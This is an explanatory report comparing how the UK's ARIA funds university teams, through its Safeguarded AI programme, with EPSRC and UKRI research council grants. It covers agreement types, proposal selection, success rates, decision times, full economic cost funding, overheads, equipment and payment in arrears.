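# How ARIA contracts with universities compared with research council grants

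## The two funders, the Safeguarded AI programme and the agreements universities sign

UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) are public bodies that spend British government money on research. UKRI is by far the larger and contains the seven research councils, the usual source of project grants for university scientists. ARIA opened in January 2023 to fund riskier work. One of its first programmes, the £59 million Safeguarded AI, funds university teams and others to develop mathematical methods for making artificial intelligence (AI) safe. ARIA's terms for those university teams differ from the councils' terms in how the funder picks projects, how much of the cost it covers, how it reviews progress and what rights it keeps over the results.

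### UKRI and ARIA

Parliament created UKRI through the Higher Education and Research Act 2017, and it began work in April 2018. Besides the research councils, UKRI includes Research England, which gives English universities block funding, and Innovate UK, which mainly supports companies. Each council funds research in a group of disciplines. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) covers mathematics, computer science and AI, so most academics working on the subjects of Safeguarded AI would otherwise apply to it.

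Before a research council awards a grant, other researchers peer review the proposal, and their scores and comments guide the council's decision. The 2017 Act gives this practice some legal backing. It requires ministers dealing with UKRI to have regard to the Haldane principle, under which decisions on individual proposals should follow an evaluation of their quality and likely impact, such as peer review.

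ARIA has its own statute, the *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022*, which prescribes no method for choosing projects. The Act's official notes trace the idea to the Queen's Speech of December 2019, when the government promised long-term funding for "visionary high-risk, high-payoff" ideas, and to a July 2020 plan to put £800 million into an independent funding body. The Act's opening part, *The Advanced Research and Invention Agency*, allows ARIA to give particular weight to the potential for significant benefits from research with a high risk of failure. ARIA must also have regard to the desirability of benefiting the United Kingdom through economic growth, scientific innovation or quality of life, though it may fund work abroad. Ministers can attach conditions to its funding and give it binding directions on national security.

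ARIA's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026), which covers the year to March 2026, describes the agency as an independent non-departmental public body. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which also funds UKRI, sponsored it at that date. ARIA then had 86 staff and 15 programmes, had committed over £500 million, and was supporting more than 200 research teams, which it calls Creators.

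DSIT plans to give UKRI £9,220 million in 2026–27 and ARIA £220 million, a ratio of about 42 to 1. By 2029–30 the ratio is due to fall to 25 to 1, with £9,986 million for UKRI and £400 million for ARIA. ARIA is due to receive £1,220 million over the four years. (DSIT put UKRI's capital budget for 2026–27 slightly higher, at £9,252.2 million, when it sought Parliament's approval for its spending.) A fairer comparison for an academic group might leave out the money that UKRI directs at government priorities and at companies. *Budget allocations for UK Research and Innovation* lists £3,653 million for "curiosity-driven research" in 2026–27, still more than 16 times ARIA's whole budget. There is no current figure for EPSRC that can be compared with earlier years, because UKRI now divides its money by purpose and warns that the new allocations do not map onto past council budgets.

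So ARIA is no substitute for the councils as a source of income for universities in general, though this can be different in a narrow field. A single ARIA programme commits tens of millions of pounds to one research question, which is a great deal of money for mathematicians working on formal guarantees for AI.

### Safeguarded AI

ARIA organises its spending around programme directors, who are scientists, engineers or entrepreneurs hired for a limited period to design a programme, shape its funding calls and manage the projects it funds. David Dalrymple, better known in the field as "davidad", designed Safeguarded AI. Research councils have no close equivalent to a programme director. Their staff run the competition, and academics do most of the judging.

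The programme began from the criticism that developers mostly judge an AI system's safety by testing it, which shows only how the system behaved in the cases they tried. Engineers who build aircraft or nuclear plants aim for stronger evidence, an estimate of how likely a dangerous failure is and an argument to support it. Safeguarded AI set out to bring such quantitative safety guarantees to AI.

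In the proposed method, people first write, with help from AI, a mathematical model of the part of the world in which a system will act. They then write a specification, a precise statement of which outcomes in that model are acceptable. Finally, software produces a proof, which a simpler program can check, that the system will stay within the specification, or that the probability of it failing to do so is below some limit. For an AI system that helps to balance an electricity grid, the model would describe generators, demand and the physics of the network, the specification would set the permitted range of frequency, and the proof might show that the chance of leaving that range in a given year is less than one in a million. Dalrymple called the assembled checking system a "gatekeeper" because it would stand between a powerful AI and the grid and let through only actions that came with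 a valid proof.

Such a guarantee can fail even when the proof is correct, because the model behind it may omit a way in which the grid can go down. Much of the programme's original research agenda addressed this weakness by calling for languages in which experts could write rich models, state their uncertainty and find each other's mistakes.

ARIA divided the work into technical areas (TAs), each with its own funding calls:

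- **TA1, scaffolding**, had four parts. TA1.1 was the theory: the mathematics of a common language for models, specifications and proofs. TA1.2 was the software to put that theory to use, TA1.3 the interfaces through which people would work with it, and TA1.4 the social questions, such as who decides what level of risk is acceptable.
- **TA2, machine learning**, was to train AI systems that could do the laborious parts, including drafting models and finding proofs.
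- **TA3, applications**, was to try the approach in real settings where safety matters, energy networks among them.

This division affected universities because the areas needed different kinds of organisation. TA1.1 required pure mathematics and theoretical computer science, which universities routinely do. TA2 required machine learning engineering on a scale that few academic groups can manage, and TA3 required partners who knew the industries concerned. ARIA has since moved parts of the programme towards technical foundations and tooling.

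### Which agreement a university signs

A team that wins ARIA funding signs one of four agreements. ARIA chooses the agreement based on whether the recipient is an "enterprise" and how mature the technology is. It measures maturity by technology readiness level (TRL), on a scale of one to nine. Level 1 is the observation of a basic principle, level 3 is an experimental proof of concept, level 6 is a prototype demonstrated in realistic conditions, and level 9 is a system in routine use.

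| Recipient | Work | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Not an enterprise, as with most university research | TRLs 1–6 | Standard Grant Agreement |
| Enterprise | Basic research, TRLs 1–3 | Basic Research Grant Agreement |
| Enterprise | More mature research and development, TRLs 3–6 | Research Contract |
| Individual outside any organisation, and not an enterprise | No level given | Research Grant to an Individual |

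The word "enterprise" comes from the Subsidy Control Act 2022, which limits the help that public bodies can give to businesses. An enterprise is anyone who offers goods or services on a market. Legal form and profit are irrelevant, so a charity or a government agency can be an enterprise. The test applies to each activity rather than to the whole institution, so a university can be an enterprise for some of its activities and not for others.

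This matters to ARIA because public money can be a subsidy under the Act only if it gives an economic advantage to an enterprise. Clause 14 of each ARIA template deals with this differently. ARIA's *Standard Grant Funding Letter* (2024), the template for the Standard Grant Agreement, relies on the funded work not being an economic activity. ARIA's *Basic Research Grant Funding Letter* (2024) accepts that the recipient may be a business and relies instead on the research having no commercial application in view. In ARIA's *Research Contract Agreement* (2024), the clause reads "not used", probably because ARIA is buying a service under a research contract, and a fair price gives the seller no special advantage.

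For example, a group of university mathematicians might develop the theory of world models under TA1.1, working at level 1 or 2, with plans to publish their results and no customers. Academic research of this kind is not an economic activity, so the university signs a Standard Grant Agreement. If the group later builds a working prototype at level 5, the agreement is still a Standard Grant, because ARIA uses the same document from level 1 to level 6 for recipients that are not enterprises.

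A unit in the same university might check safety-critical software for aerospace firms at commercial rates. ARIA gives a very similar example, a university organisation doing contract research for a drug company, and treats it as an enterprise for that activity. If ARIA funded the unit to adapt its commercial checking service for AI controllers, at level 4 or 5, the university would sign a research contract under the rule. If the unit's staff instead joined the mathematicians on open academic research, the university would again receive a Standard Grant.

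Some cases between these two are unclear, such as a laboratory that publishes its software freely but sells support for it. ARIA advises applicants who are unsure to take independent advice. A university has good reason to do so, because the Standard Grant requires it to take all reasonable steps to keep the work non-economic. If a court finds that the grant was a prohibited subsidy, ARIA may terminate the agreement and demand back everything it has paid.

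A university can also take part without signing any of the four. When several organisations apply together, ARIA signs an agreement only with the lead applicant and treats the rest as subcontractors. The lead must then bind each of them to terms that protect ARIA at least as well as the lead's own terms do. If a company leads the bid and signs a research contract, its university partner could therefore have to work under conditions that ARIA wrote for commercial suppliers, even though the university would have received a grant if it had applied by itself.

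### Grants and research contracts

The phrase "ARIA contract", common in universities, is therefore loose usage for most of their teams. ARIA uses "contract" this way too. Its *Re-thickening Arctic Sea Ice* (2025), a letter of 29 May 2025 to the University of Cambridge, is a Standard Grant Funding Letter, but the agency's file name for it includes the words "final contract for signature". The phrase is partly right, because both parties to a Standard Grant confirm that they intend it to bind them legally, and its liability clause covers breach of contract. But a Standard Grant is not a research contract in ARIA's own sense of the term.

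The Cambridge letter belongs to Exploring Climate Cooling, an ARIA programme on ways to slow or reverse warming, and other agreements from that programme show how the rule applies. University College London (UCL) received a Standard Grant of £359,948 in ARIA's *How to speak about climate cooling* (2025). Southern Cross University in Australia received one of £1,035,718 in ARIA's *Marine Cloud Brightening in a complex world* (2025). The Planetary Sunshade Foundation, based in California, received a Basic Research Grant in ARIA's *Planetary Sunshade Baseline Survey* (2025), while the Degrees Initiative, a London non-profit, received a research contract worth up to £2,078,254 in ARIA's *GRID-CC* (2025). All four had answered the same programme's call. Neither a recipient's non-profit status nor the subject of its research was enough to determine which agreement it signed.

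The two kinds of agreement differ first in purpose. A grant supports activities that the university has proposed, whereas a contractor, according to ARIA's offer letter, carries out its project "at the direction of and for the benefit of ARIA's programmes". The difference in control is smaller than this wording suggests, because a university with a Standard Grant cannot change its project without ARIA's written agreement and cannot unreasonably refuse changes that ARIA requests. ARIA also tells grant holders that its involvement will not be "purely administrative". An academic used to research council grants would probably notice ARIA's influence under either agreement.

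They differ more sharply in how ARIA pays. Under the Standard Grant, ARIA repays eligible costs that the university has already incurred, monthly or quarterly in arrears. It covers the project's full economic cost (FEC), including staff time, buildings and central services, but no profit. A research council normally covers 80% of FEC. A contractor may add a profit margin of up to 10%, but its payments depend on progress towards agreed outputs, and ARIA can suspend them if it reasonably judges progress to be unsatisfactory. Under the grant, the university also has agreed outputs, which ARIA calls milestones, each with a measure and a date. Missing one does not in itself delay payment for costs already incurred, but ARIA reviews progress against the milestones each quarter and can end the grant. Some grants also contain go/no-go milestones, when ARIA decides at its sole discretion whether the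 work continues.

A contractor takes on heavier duties in return for its margin. It must protect ARIA against claims by third parties over the services it supplies, an obligation that does not appear in the Standard Grant's liability clause. It must also give government bodies a discount on products that use foreground IP, which is intellectual property in the results of the funded project, as opposed to the background IP that a team brings from elsewhere. Under the contract template, the discount lasts until government bodies' total savings reach twice the project's approved cost, so a £1 million contract carries up to £2 million in discounts. After that, government pays no more than the contractor's best price to any other customer for the same quantity. Universities with a Standard Grant have only this last obligation, which will seldom affect a group that mainly produces theorems.

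### The texts behind the comparison

ARIA has revised its agreements several times. The Standard Grant had reached version 1.3 by March 2023 (ARIA, 2023). Most of the clauses discussed above come from version 1.6, dated 30 October 2024, and the grant to an individual has the same version number and date (ARIA, 2024). ARIA used version 1.7 for the contract it issued to the Degrees Initiative in July 2025 and for its letter to UCL of 19 August 2025. No later version has come to light, though ARIA may well have written one.

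Version 1.7 keeps most of the text of version 1.6. It renames "Agreed Outputs" as "Milestones" and lets ARIA publish them after the university has had a chance to request redactions. It also relaxes the audit rules for smaller awards. Version 1.6 required every university to supply an independent accountant's certificate each year, but under version 1.7 UCL, whose grant is below £500,000, has to supply one only at the end.

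Grant letters with the same version number can still set different conditions, however. ARIA issued its letters to UCL and Southern Cross three days apart. Both are labelled 1.7, and in both the paragraph reserved for amendments is marked "not used". Of the two grants, only Southern Cross's includes a clause on go/no-go milestones, and only Southern Cross's limits ARIA's requests for information to ten years after the funding ends. Both differences are in the body of the conditions, so a university has to read its own copy in full, not just the version number and the amendments paragraph, to know what it has agreed to.

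This report compares ARIA's agreements with a single research council document, UKRI's standard terms and conditions for grants costed at full economic cost, which applies to awards from all seven councils. The university holds the grant, not the academic who leads the project, and the award letter can add conditions for a particular scheme. The councils use no enterprise test to decide which agreement a successful applicant signs, because they restrict who can apply. Most of their grants are open only to universities and other approved research organisations, and companies that want UKRI's support generally go to Innovate UK, which has its own terms. ARIA opens its calls to universities, companies, charities and individuals, and classifies recipients after selecting them.

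## How proposals are chosen

An ARIA programme director reviews the proposals for their programme alongside other experts and chooses which ones to fund, subject to the chief executive's approval. Research councils divide this work among more people. Academics review and rank the proposals, while council staff pick the reviewers and work out how many awards the budget will cover.

Suppose a group of university computer scientists wanted, in 2025, to write software that checks proofs about the controllers of physical systems, such as those that keep an electricity grid at the right frequency. The group could have taken the idea to ARIA, which wanted proof-checking as one of the components of TA1.2, or to EPSRC as an ordinary research proposal.

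### From programme thesis to funding call

An ARIA programme starts with a thesis, in which its director explains what problem the programme will address and why a particular approach might work. ARIA expects directors to hold workshops and invite comments while they develop a programme, which is probably an academic's best chance to influence what it will fund. Once a call for proposals opens, staff stop meeting potential applicants one to one so that nobody gains an unfair advantage.

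ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), the call for TA1.2 and TA1.3, opened on 11 February 2025. It offered a total of £14.2 million to between three and six teams, for 27 months of work on TA1.2 or 30 months on TA1.3. Applications could run to four pages for one area or seven for both. Within that limit, applicants had to describe their research and team and propose a project plan with draft milestones for each quarter.

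The call had a single stage, whereas ARIA's usual process has two. Applicants first submit a concept paper of up to three pages, and ARIA encourages or discourages a full proposal. They then decide for themselves whether to submit one.

Universities were eligible for TA1.2 and TA1.3, but ARIA was "primarily looking for applications from software development organisations". The computer scientists would therefore have needed to show they could deliver reliable, well-documented software as well as new theory.

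### Review and decision at ARIA

ARIA described its selection process in a June 2024 document (ARIA, 2024). A member of staff first checks the applicant's identity, any national security risks, conflicts of interest and the format of the proposal. A technical member of staff then checks that the proposal is within the scope of the call, and the programme director reviews that check. If a proposal clearly fails at this point, ARIA rejects it without a full review.

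The director and at least three other experts assess the rest. At least two of the experts must come from outside ARIA, and at least one reviewer must be based in the UK. For TA1.2 and TA1.3 they used six criteria. Three were whether the project would add something unique to the programme, whether it differed from work already under way elsewhere, and whether its plan, team and costs were well defined. The other three were whether the applicants had dealt with ethical, legal and regulatory risks, whether they knew the problem deeply and had the "intrinsic motivation" to work on it, and how the project would benefit the UK.

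Each reviewer scores every criterion and then gives the proposal an overall score, which need not be the sum or average of the criterion scores. ARIA expects good proposals to "spike", meaning to be outstanding in some respects and weaker in others. An original proof-checking method with a rough delivery plan could therefore beat a proposal that was merely sound throughout.

ARIA's outside experts advise on proposals, but no reviewer "has the power to advance or reject candidates", and applicants do not pass or fail the expert review. The director meets the reviewers to discuss each proposal and can question applicants in writing or in conversation. ARIA provisionally set aside 24 and 25 April 2025 for conversations with TA1.2 and TA1.3 applicants.

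The director then draws up a proposed portfolio and defends it at a formal selection meeting, where colleagues check whether the review was fair and whether the choices fit the programme's objective. The director can change the list after the meeting. The chief executive, who in 2026 was Kathleen Fisher according to ARIA, gives final approval. ARIA's Board members do not see the proposals or take part in these decisions.

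In effect, the director decides and the chief executive signs off. Under the documents, the chief executive can refuse a recommendation, but there is no provision for reviewers to appeal to anyone above the director.

A director who is choosing a portfolio may pass over a high-scoring proposal for a lower-scoring one that adds a missing skill. ARIA doubted that any one applicant would have all the skills that TA1.2 required, and hoped to assemble them from a few teams with different specialities. If two groups submitted excellent proposals for a proof checker, the director might fund only one of them and give the remaining money to a lower-scoring team that could build the version control system.

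ARIA also lets its staff use generative AI during selection to identify strengths and weaknesses, to look for inconsistencies or as "an additional reviewer". A member of staff must read and question the output, and a person remains responsible for the decision. ARIA tells its external reviewers not to put application content into generative AI tools.

The process varies somewhat between calls. For TA2, the machine learning part of Safeguarded AI, ARIA added an early check on quality as well as scope. The director and a technical member of staff judged each proposal independently, and both had to agree before ARIA could reject it on quality at that stage. ARIA's leadership also had to approve every external reviewer. In the second phase, the director and reviewers met the shortlisted applicants. For opportunity seeds, which are awards of £10,000 to £500,000 for smaller projects, ARIA's chief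 technology officer gives final approval instead of its chief executive.

After ARIA selects a proposal, it still has to agree terms with the applicant. For TA1.2 and TA1.3, ARIA planned a first call between the director and the lead researcher within 15 working days of telling applicants the result. They would then negotiate the activities, milestones and budget while ARIA carried out due diligence. ARIA expected to sign within eight weeks. ARIA does not require the university's consent when an academic applies, but requires it before the agreement can begin, so the university's contracts office would need to be ready for this process.

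ARIA awards funding through competition by default, but it reserves the right to make direct awards in some circumstances, so a university team could receive money without entering an open call.

### The same proposal at a research council

The proof-checking group could ask EPSRC for a standard research grant. According to EPSRC's *Standard research*, staff check that the documents are complete and that most of the research falls within engineering and the physical sciences. They then assign the proposal to a theme. The main criterion is the quality of the research, as judged by independent peer reviewers.

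EPSRC's portfolio managers choose the reviewers. EPSRC's *What happens after you submit your proposal* explains that they classify each proposal by research area, topic and keywords to find people with the right expertise. This gives them power over the assessment, since a specialist in formal proof and an engineer who runs power networks might see different faults in the same proof checker.

EPSRC tries to pass the reviewers' written comments to the applicants before the panel meets so that they can respond. If a reviewer objected that the software would be too slow for a real grid, the group could reply with test results. ARIA applicants have no equivalent right of reply and can answer a doubt only if the director asks about it.

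A panel then ranks the proposals, generally 40 to 50 per meeting. An EPSRC programme manager decides how far down the list to fund, based on a budget that senior staff called theme leaders have already estimated. EPSRC's *How we allocate our research budget* lists the factors that determine spending across panels as the quality of proposals, the level of demand and the availability of funds.

EPSRC staff therefore influence the result by choosing reviewers and controlling the money, but they do not assemble a set of projects around their own thesis, as an ARIA director does. The panel might rank the proof checker against work on unrelated questions, and it could fund two proof checkers if both ranked high enough.

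### Scope as a filter

The scope of an ARIA call excludes many academics' proposals before any reviewer reads them. In the TA1.2 and TA1.3 call, ARIA ruled out "notions of AI safety that do not include formal quantitative guarantees". It also ruled out general software development and products that only add a new interface or set of instructions to an existing language model.

University groups that study the inner workings of neural networks, or that attack models to find dangerous behaviour, work on AI safety by most definitions. ARIA would still have rejected their proposals to this call at the scope check, however good the science, unless they tied the work to a formal guarantee. It would also have rejected a proposal from an academic who thought quantitative guarantees were unworkable for advanced AI and wanted to test an alternative.

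The exclusion exists because the programme's parts have to fit together. A good paper on an unrelated safety method would not help the TA1.2 teams build their software. ARIA accepts the drawback that applicants compete over how to carry out the thesis and cannot propose a different one.

Applicants to a council's open call choose their own research questions. UKRI plans to invest £3.3 billion in this kind of research over four years through its seven councils. UKRI's *Our objectives and key results 2026-2027* (2026) puts the amount for 2026–27 at £815 million, less than four times ARIA's whole budget for the year. UKRI's spending on open calls is therefore much closer to ARIA's budget than its total budget is.

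Councils also run targeted calls on topics they choose. UKRI's *Next generation artificial intelligence (AI)* invites proposals on explainable AI, meaning systems whose outputs people can understand. Projects can cost up to £602,500 at FEC, must start on 1 February 2027 and can last up to two years. The proof-checking group might struggle to fit its idea into that call. UKRI also sometimes closes existing routes. From 1 December 2025, EPSRC paused applications for its large programme grants in clean growth, manufacturing and quantum technologies, but kept its other themes open.

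### Success rates and decision times

UKRI funded 3,567 of the 19,082 applications it assessed in 2025–26, an award rate of 19%, according to UKRI's *Statistical Publication*. The rate was 21% in 2024–25 and 27% in 2023–24.

The success rate fell because the number of awards dropped by 53% between 2023–24 and 2025–26, while the number of applications UKRI assessed dropped by only 32%. UKRI attributes the drop in awards partly to its decisions to commit less money in advance and to pause some funding calls. It also cites the government's spending cycle, in which old programmes wind down before new ones begin.

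These figures include companies applying to Innovate UK, so they are a poor guide to an academic's chances at EPSRC. The latest separate figure found for EPSRC, from a Times Higher Education table, is 26% for 2022–23, down from 36% two years earlier. It is too old to use as an estimate of a university group's chances now.

No success rate has been found for Safeguarded AI or for ARIA as a whole. In the TA1.2 and TA1.3 call, ARIA said how many teams it expected to fund, but the success rate also depends on how many applied. Nobody outside ARIA can therefore say with confidence whether its funding is easier or harder to win than a research council's.

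ARIA planned to notify TA1.2 and TA1.3 applicants on 7 May 2025, 28 days after the deadline of 9 April. If signing then took the full eight weeks, contracts would be signed 84 days after the deadline. ARIA warned that it might extend its planned dates if it received many applications.

UKRI publishes actual medians, and has promised to cut them:

| Type of UKRI award | Median days to decision, 2025–26 | Target for April 2027 | Target for 2031 |
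|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant-led | 194.5 | 180 | 90 |
| Targeted | 127 | 120 | 60 |

An ARIA call is most fairly compared with UKRI's targeted awards, since the funder chooses the topic in both cases. UKRI takes more than four times as long over these awards as ARIA planned to take over TA1.2 and TA1.3. ARIA's four-page applications are quicker to read than long ones, and ARIA also saves time by omitting the applicant's response. ARIA's figure excludes the time the director spent on the thesis and the call, but applicants have no proposal under review during that period.

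A difference of several months matters to a university group with researchers on short contracts, because a postdoctoral researcher whose salary runs out in the summer may have left by the time a council decides.

### UKRI's changes to peer review

UKRI has begun to change how it assesses proposals, partly to save time and partly because generative AI has made applications easier to write. In 2025 it piloted distributed peer review, in which applicants assess one another's proposals. UKRI found that this cut the time between deadline and decision by 53% to 65%.

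If UKRI achieved the same saving everywhere, its median time for applicant-led awards would fall to between 68 and 91 days, roughly its aim for 2031. But it plans to use distributed review only for suitable calls with many applicants. Distributed review also gives reviewers more reason to mark down rivals than they would have if they had no proposal in the competition.

In September 2026 UKRI announced eight changes to assessment, to take effect from October. It will make more use of distributed review and interviews, and put more of its money for government priorities into larger, longer awards. It will test whether staff can reject weak applications before reviewers see them, and will try giving criteria different weights. By January 2027 it expects to publish guidance that lets applicant-led calls give specific weight to novelty.

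Another change is more frequent "demand management", or limits on applications. *The challenges of grant assessment reform* (Salmon, 2026) gives the example of a doctoral training call in which each organisation could lead only one bid. Such a limit moves part of the selection into the university, where a committee has to decide whose idea goes forward. Salmon cites a warning from an earlier UKRI-commissioned review of peer review that universities may be less experienced at making these choices. ARIA sets no limit on the number of applications from one institution.

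UKRI is also giving its own programme directors, who have the same title as ARIA's, more freedom to decide how to assess each call. UKRI has not said that they may pick the winning projects themselves.

Some observers doubt that UKRI will meet its targets. Coe and Salmon, in *UKRI’s new strategy*, say that experiments with new methods take up staff time before they save any, and that even the modest reduction due by April 2027 could prove "a stretch". UKRI aims to cut the applicant-led median by only about 7% in the first year, and then to halve it in the following four. Universities have generally welcomed the aim. In Times Higher Education's *UKRI to accelerate research grant funding decisions* (2026), Libby Hackett, chief executive of the Russell Group of research universities, said she expected less bureaucracy and faster decisions to help researchers work with more confidence.

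UKRI has been more cautious with AI than with the other changes, at least in its central plans. It will start with a retrospective trial that compares an AI system's assessments of old applications with the decisions people made. A cybersecurity call elsewhere in the system has shown why researchers are wary. In September 2026 Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026) reported that AI had eliminated half the applications to the call before any human read them. The following month, Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026) reported that CRANE, which was responsible for the call, had agreed after a backlash to look at all the applications again. ARIA's published rules would not allow this kind of rejection, because a member of staff has to review every proposal that AI helps to assess.

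### Objections to the director's role

The drawback of giving one person so much influence is that a whole programme may reflect that person's taste. A director who prefers one branch of mathematics can favour it in the thesis, the call, the review and the final recommendation. An academic who works in another branch may find no other ARIA programme that suits their work.

ARIA's directors must use published criteria, hear from at least three other experts, justify their choices at the selection meeting and obtain the chief executive's approval. These steps should catch careless or unfair decisions, but they offer less protection against a director's narrow taste, because everyone involved judges the proposals against an agenda that the director wrote. Directors serve for a limited period, so one person's preferences do not govern a field indefinitely. ARIA would probably reply that proposals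 are meant to serve the director's agenda, and that a committee would be less willing to back an unusual idea. Researchers have compared the results of selection by directors and by committees, and the evidence is mixed.

Conflicts of interest are a serious worry in a small field, where the programme director is likely to know many of the applicants. ARIA bars its staff and their family members from applying for its funding, along with any organisation in which one of them is a board director or has significant control. In its guidelines for full proposals, ARIA (2024) asks applicants to describe any perceived conflict with the programme director. A director with a real or perceived conflict cannot see the proposal, and another programme director leads the evaluation instead.

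These rules are fairly strict on paper, but ARIA's selection document does not define how close a relationship must be to count as a conflict, so former colleagues, co-authors and intellectual allies will be the hard cases. A director who steps aside also does so too late to affect the call itself, which they may have written with certain people's research in mind. Council reviewers have friends and rivals too, but a single reviewer has much less influence over the result than an ARIA director.

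ARIA does not give feedback on unsuccessful applications. In calls that begin with concept papers, applicants learn whether ARIA thinks a full proposal would be competitive. TA1.2 and TA1.3 had no such stage, so a rejected group could have received only the decision. Rejected groups may apply again, and ARIA encourages them to submit something materially different, but this is hard to do without knowing what was wrong with the first application.

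EPSRC sends applicants all the reviewers' comments, whether or not they win funding. The panel itself rarely gives feedback, and some reviews are poor, but rejected applicants usually still get several experts' opinions to use in their next proposal. ARIA's other checks don't make up for the loss of this feedback. This may be a good reason for an early-career academic to try a council first.

Outsiders also have trouble seeing how ARIA chooses proposals. The Freedom of Information Act 2000 gives the public a right to request information from public bodies, including UKRI and most universities, but Parliament exempted ARIA when it created the agency in 2022. Ministers argued that handling requests would burden a small organisation, while critics thought that an agency with such freedom to choose its recipients needed more scrutiny. A journalist can still ask a university for documents about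 its ARIA project, but this would not reveal the proposals that ARIA rejected from companies or the director's reasons for preferring one team to another.

ARIA publishes the names of those it funds and has released some of its signed agreements, including the climate letters discussed earlier. But readers cannot see how many applied, so they cannot test whether a director favours a particular university or circle of researchers. UKRI, by contrast, publishes award rates each year and details of individual awards, and EPSRC aims to name the members of each panel about a month after the meeting.

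ARIA also answers to Parliament. It must lay an annual report and accounts before Parliament, select committees can question its leaders, and the National Audit Office, which examines public spending on Parliament's behalf, can investigate it. The National Audit Office's *UK Research and Innovation* (2025) examined UKRI's grants when UKRI was deciding on almost 29,000 applications a year. Such an inquiry can expose a badly run system or misuse of money, but it comes long after the funding decisions, and auditors do not normally judge whether a particular project deserved its grant.

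## Which costs each funder pays

On a project costed at £1 million, a university can receive up to £200,000 more from ARIA, which pays 100% of FEC, than from the councils, which usually pay 80%. In return, the university has to pay the bills before ARIA reimburses it, and its staff have to send ARIA more evidence of what they spent.

### Full economic cost

A project's full economic cost (FEC) includes both the costs that arise from it alone and its share of things the university would pay for anyway. "Directly incurred" costs arise from the project alone, and the university can trace them through invoices or timesheets. UKRI's *How to include costs in your application* gives travel and consumables as examples. "Directly allocated" costs are the project's estimated share of things it uses alongside other work, such as buildings, research facilities and often the time of the academic in charge.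 "Indirect" costs are its share of central services, including personnel, finance, IT and the library.

Universities calculate the shared costs with a common method, the Transparent Approach to Costing (TRAC). As UKRI describes it, a university starts with the total spending in its accounts and adds a margin for future investment. It then divides the total among departments and activities, based on how academics spend their time and how much space each activity occupies. This gives a yearly rate per full-time researcher, which the university multiplies by the number of researchers on a project.

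UKRI's *Funding assurance programme* puts the indirect rate for 2025–26 at £57,503 per full-time researcher at the lower quartile of universities and £68,839 at the upper quartile. Buildings other than laboratories add £7,328 at the lower quartile and £11,707 at the upper. Universities with less than £3 million a year in research income from public sponsors can use the lower-quartile figures instead of calculating their own.

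Suppose the group that wants to build a proof checker employs three full-time researchers for two years, and its leader spends a fifth of their time on the project. Buildings and central services would cost about £415,000 at the lower rates and about £515,000 at the upper rates. These overheads could therefore make up around half of a £1 million project, and two universities could quote prices £100,000 apart for the same team.

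### 80% and 100%

If EPSRC funded the £1 million project at the normal rate, it would pay £800,000. By accepting the grant, the university would agree to provide the other £200,000, and UKRI requires it to commit that money before the project starts. Much of this share may be salaries and buildings that the university already pays for, so the research group might never receive £200,000 in cash. But the university still has to cover its share from other income, such as student fees or Research England's block funding.

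Money from a company does not reduce the university's share. UKRI treats a partner's contribution as additional to FEC and pays 80% of the project's other costs. It pays 100% for a few exceptions, including social surveys by outside contractors, and individual calls can add others. For other subcontractors, it pays the normal 80%.

ARIA would pay up to the full £1 million. It offers full funding because it expects its projects to "push the limits of the typical pace and incentive structures within universities", and because it thinks paying in full will keep universities aligned with its objectives. It also points out that some universities can subsidise research from other income more easily than others, so full funding gives them more equal access to its programmes. ARIA also uses full funding to justify limiting the equity a university can take in companies that use the results.

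The second reason is persuasive, since a university in financial trouble might be unable to commit its 20% and so have to turn down a council grant. But richer universities still have some advantage with ARIA, because it lets universities ask for less than 100% of FEC and considers any contribution of their own when it judges the strength of a proposal. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI TA2 Phase 1 proposal guidelines* (2025) say that a contribution is not essential but is welcome if it would improve the quality of the work or speed it up.

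ARIA does not always pay for a whole project. In its grant to Southern Cross University, ARIA estimated the total cost of the cloud-brightening project at £15 million. It committed about £1 million, for the first phase only, and offered up to £3,964,282 more if the university could raise £10 million elsewhere, in cash or in kind. ARIA would then pay for a third of the work. The project needs ships and aircraft, which few mathematics projects do, so it is probably an unusual case. Still, "100%" applies only to the costs ARIA has agreed to fund, and these may cover only part of the work the researchers want to do.

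A university cannot use ARIA money to cover the costs that a council grant leaves unpaid. The terms of ARIA's grant forbid other government funding for the same activities, and UKRI can terminate a grant if it finds that the grant holder already has competitively awarded funding for the same project.

### How ARIA treats overheads

ARIA's *Eligible expenditure guidance* (2026) lets a university charge overheads calculated using TRAC if it has full evidence for the costs and an auditor could check them. ARIA can reject any calculation of indirect costs that it thinks the university has not justified. The university can instead charge a flat 25% of labour costs and 5% of all other costs, without having to justify the amount.

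The flat charge is simpler, but choosing it would cost most universities a lot of money. If the proof-checking group spent £500,000 on staff and £85,000 on everything else, the flat charge would bring in £129,250, compared with about £415,000 at the lower TRAC rates.

The ARIA grant template defines eligible expenditure as "payments made by" the university, and ARIA pays no profit on grants. But a TRAC rate includes estimates and a margin for future investment, which are not payments in the ordinary sense. According to the same definition, ARIA's rules provide for reimbursement at FEC, so ARIA presumably accepts a properly calculated TRAC rate without adjustment. A university would be wise to agree its rates with ARIA before it signs.

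### Equipment

A university can sometimes recover less of the price of equipment from ARIA than from a council. If equipment will last well beyond the project, ARIA may pay only part of its cost. Suppose the proof-checking group buys a £60,000 computer server that should last five years and uses it on a two-year project. ARIA publishes no formula, but if it paid for two of the five years, it would contribute £24,000. A council paying its normal 80% would contribute £48,000. ARIA also excludes the purchase of assets unless the university's funding letter allows capital spending.

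Under version 1.7 of ARIA's Standard Grant, equipment remains the university's property when the funding ends. Universities also keep equipment they buy with council grants, but if they stop needing it during the grant, UKRI can decide what happens to it and claim the proceeds of any sale.

The councils have more rules than ARIA about buying equipment. Items under £25,000 go under "other costs" rather than equipment. The university must consult professional procurement staff on contracts above £25,000, and it needs UKRI's approval to buy any equipment in the last six months of a grant. ARIA requires more record-keeping afterwards. Its grant to Southern Cross requires the university to keep a register of everything it bought or improved with the money for up to seven years after the funding ends.

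### Payment in arrears

ARIA pays in arrears, normally each quarter, so a university's outlay depends on how quickly it and ARIA handle each claim. Under version 1.7, the university must submit its claim within 15 working days (about three weeks) of the end of the quarter. ARIA then has 14 days to approve or refuse the claim, and another 16 days to pay.

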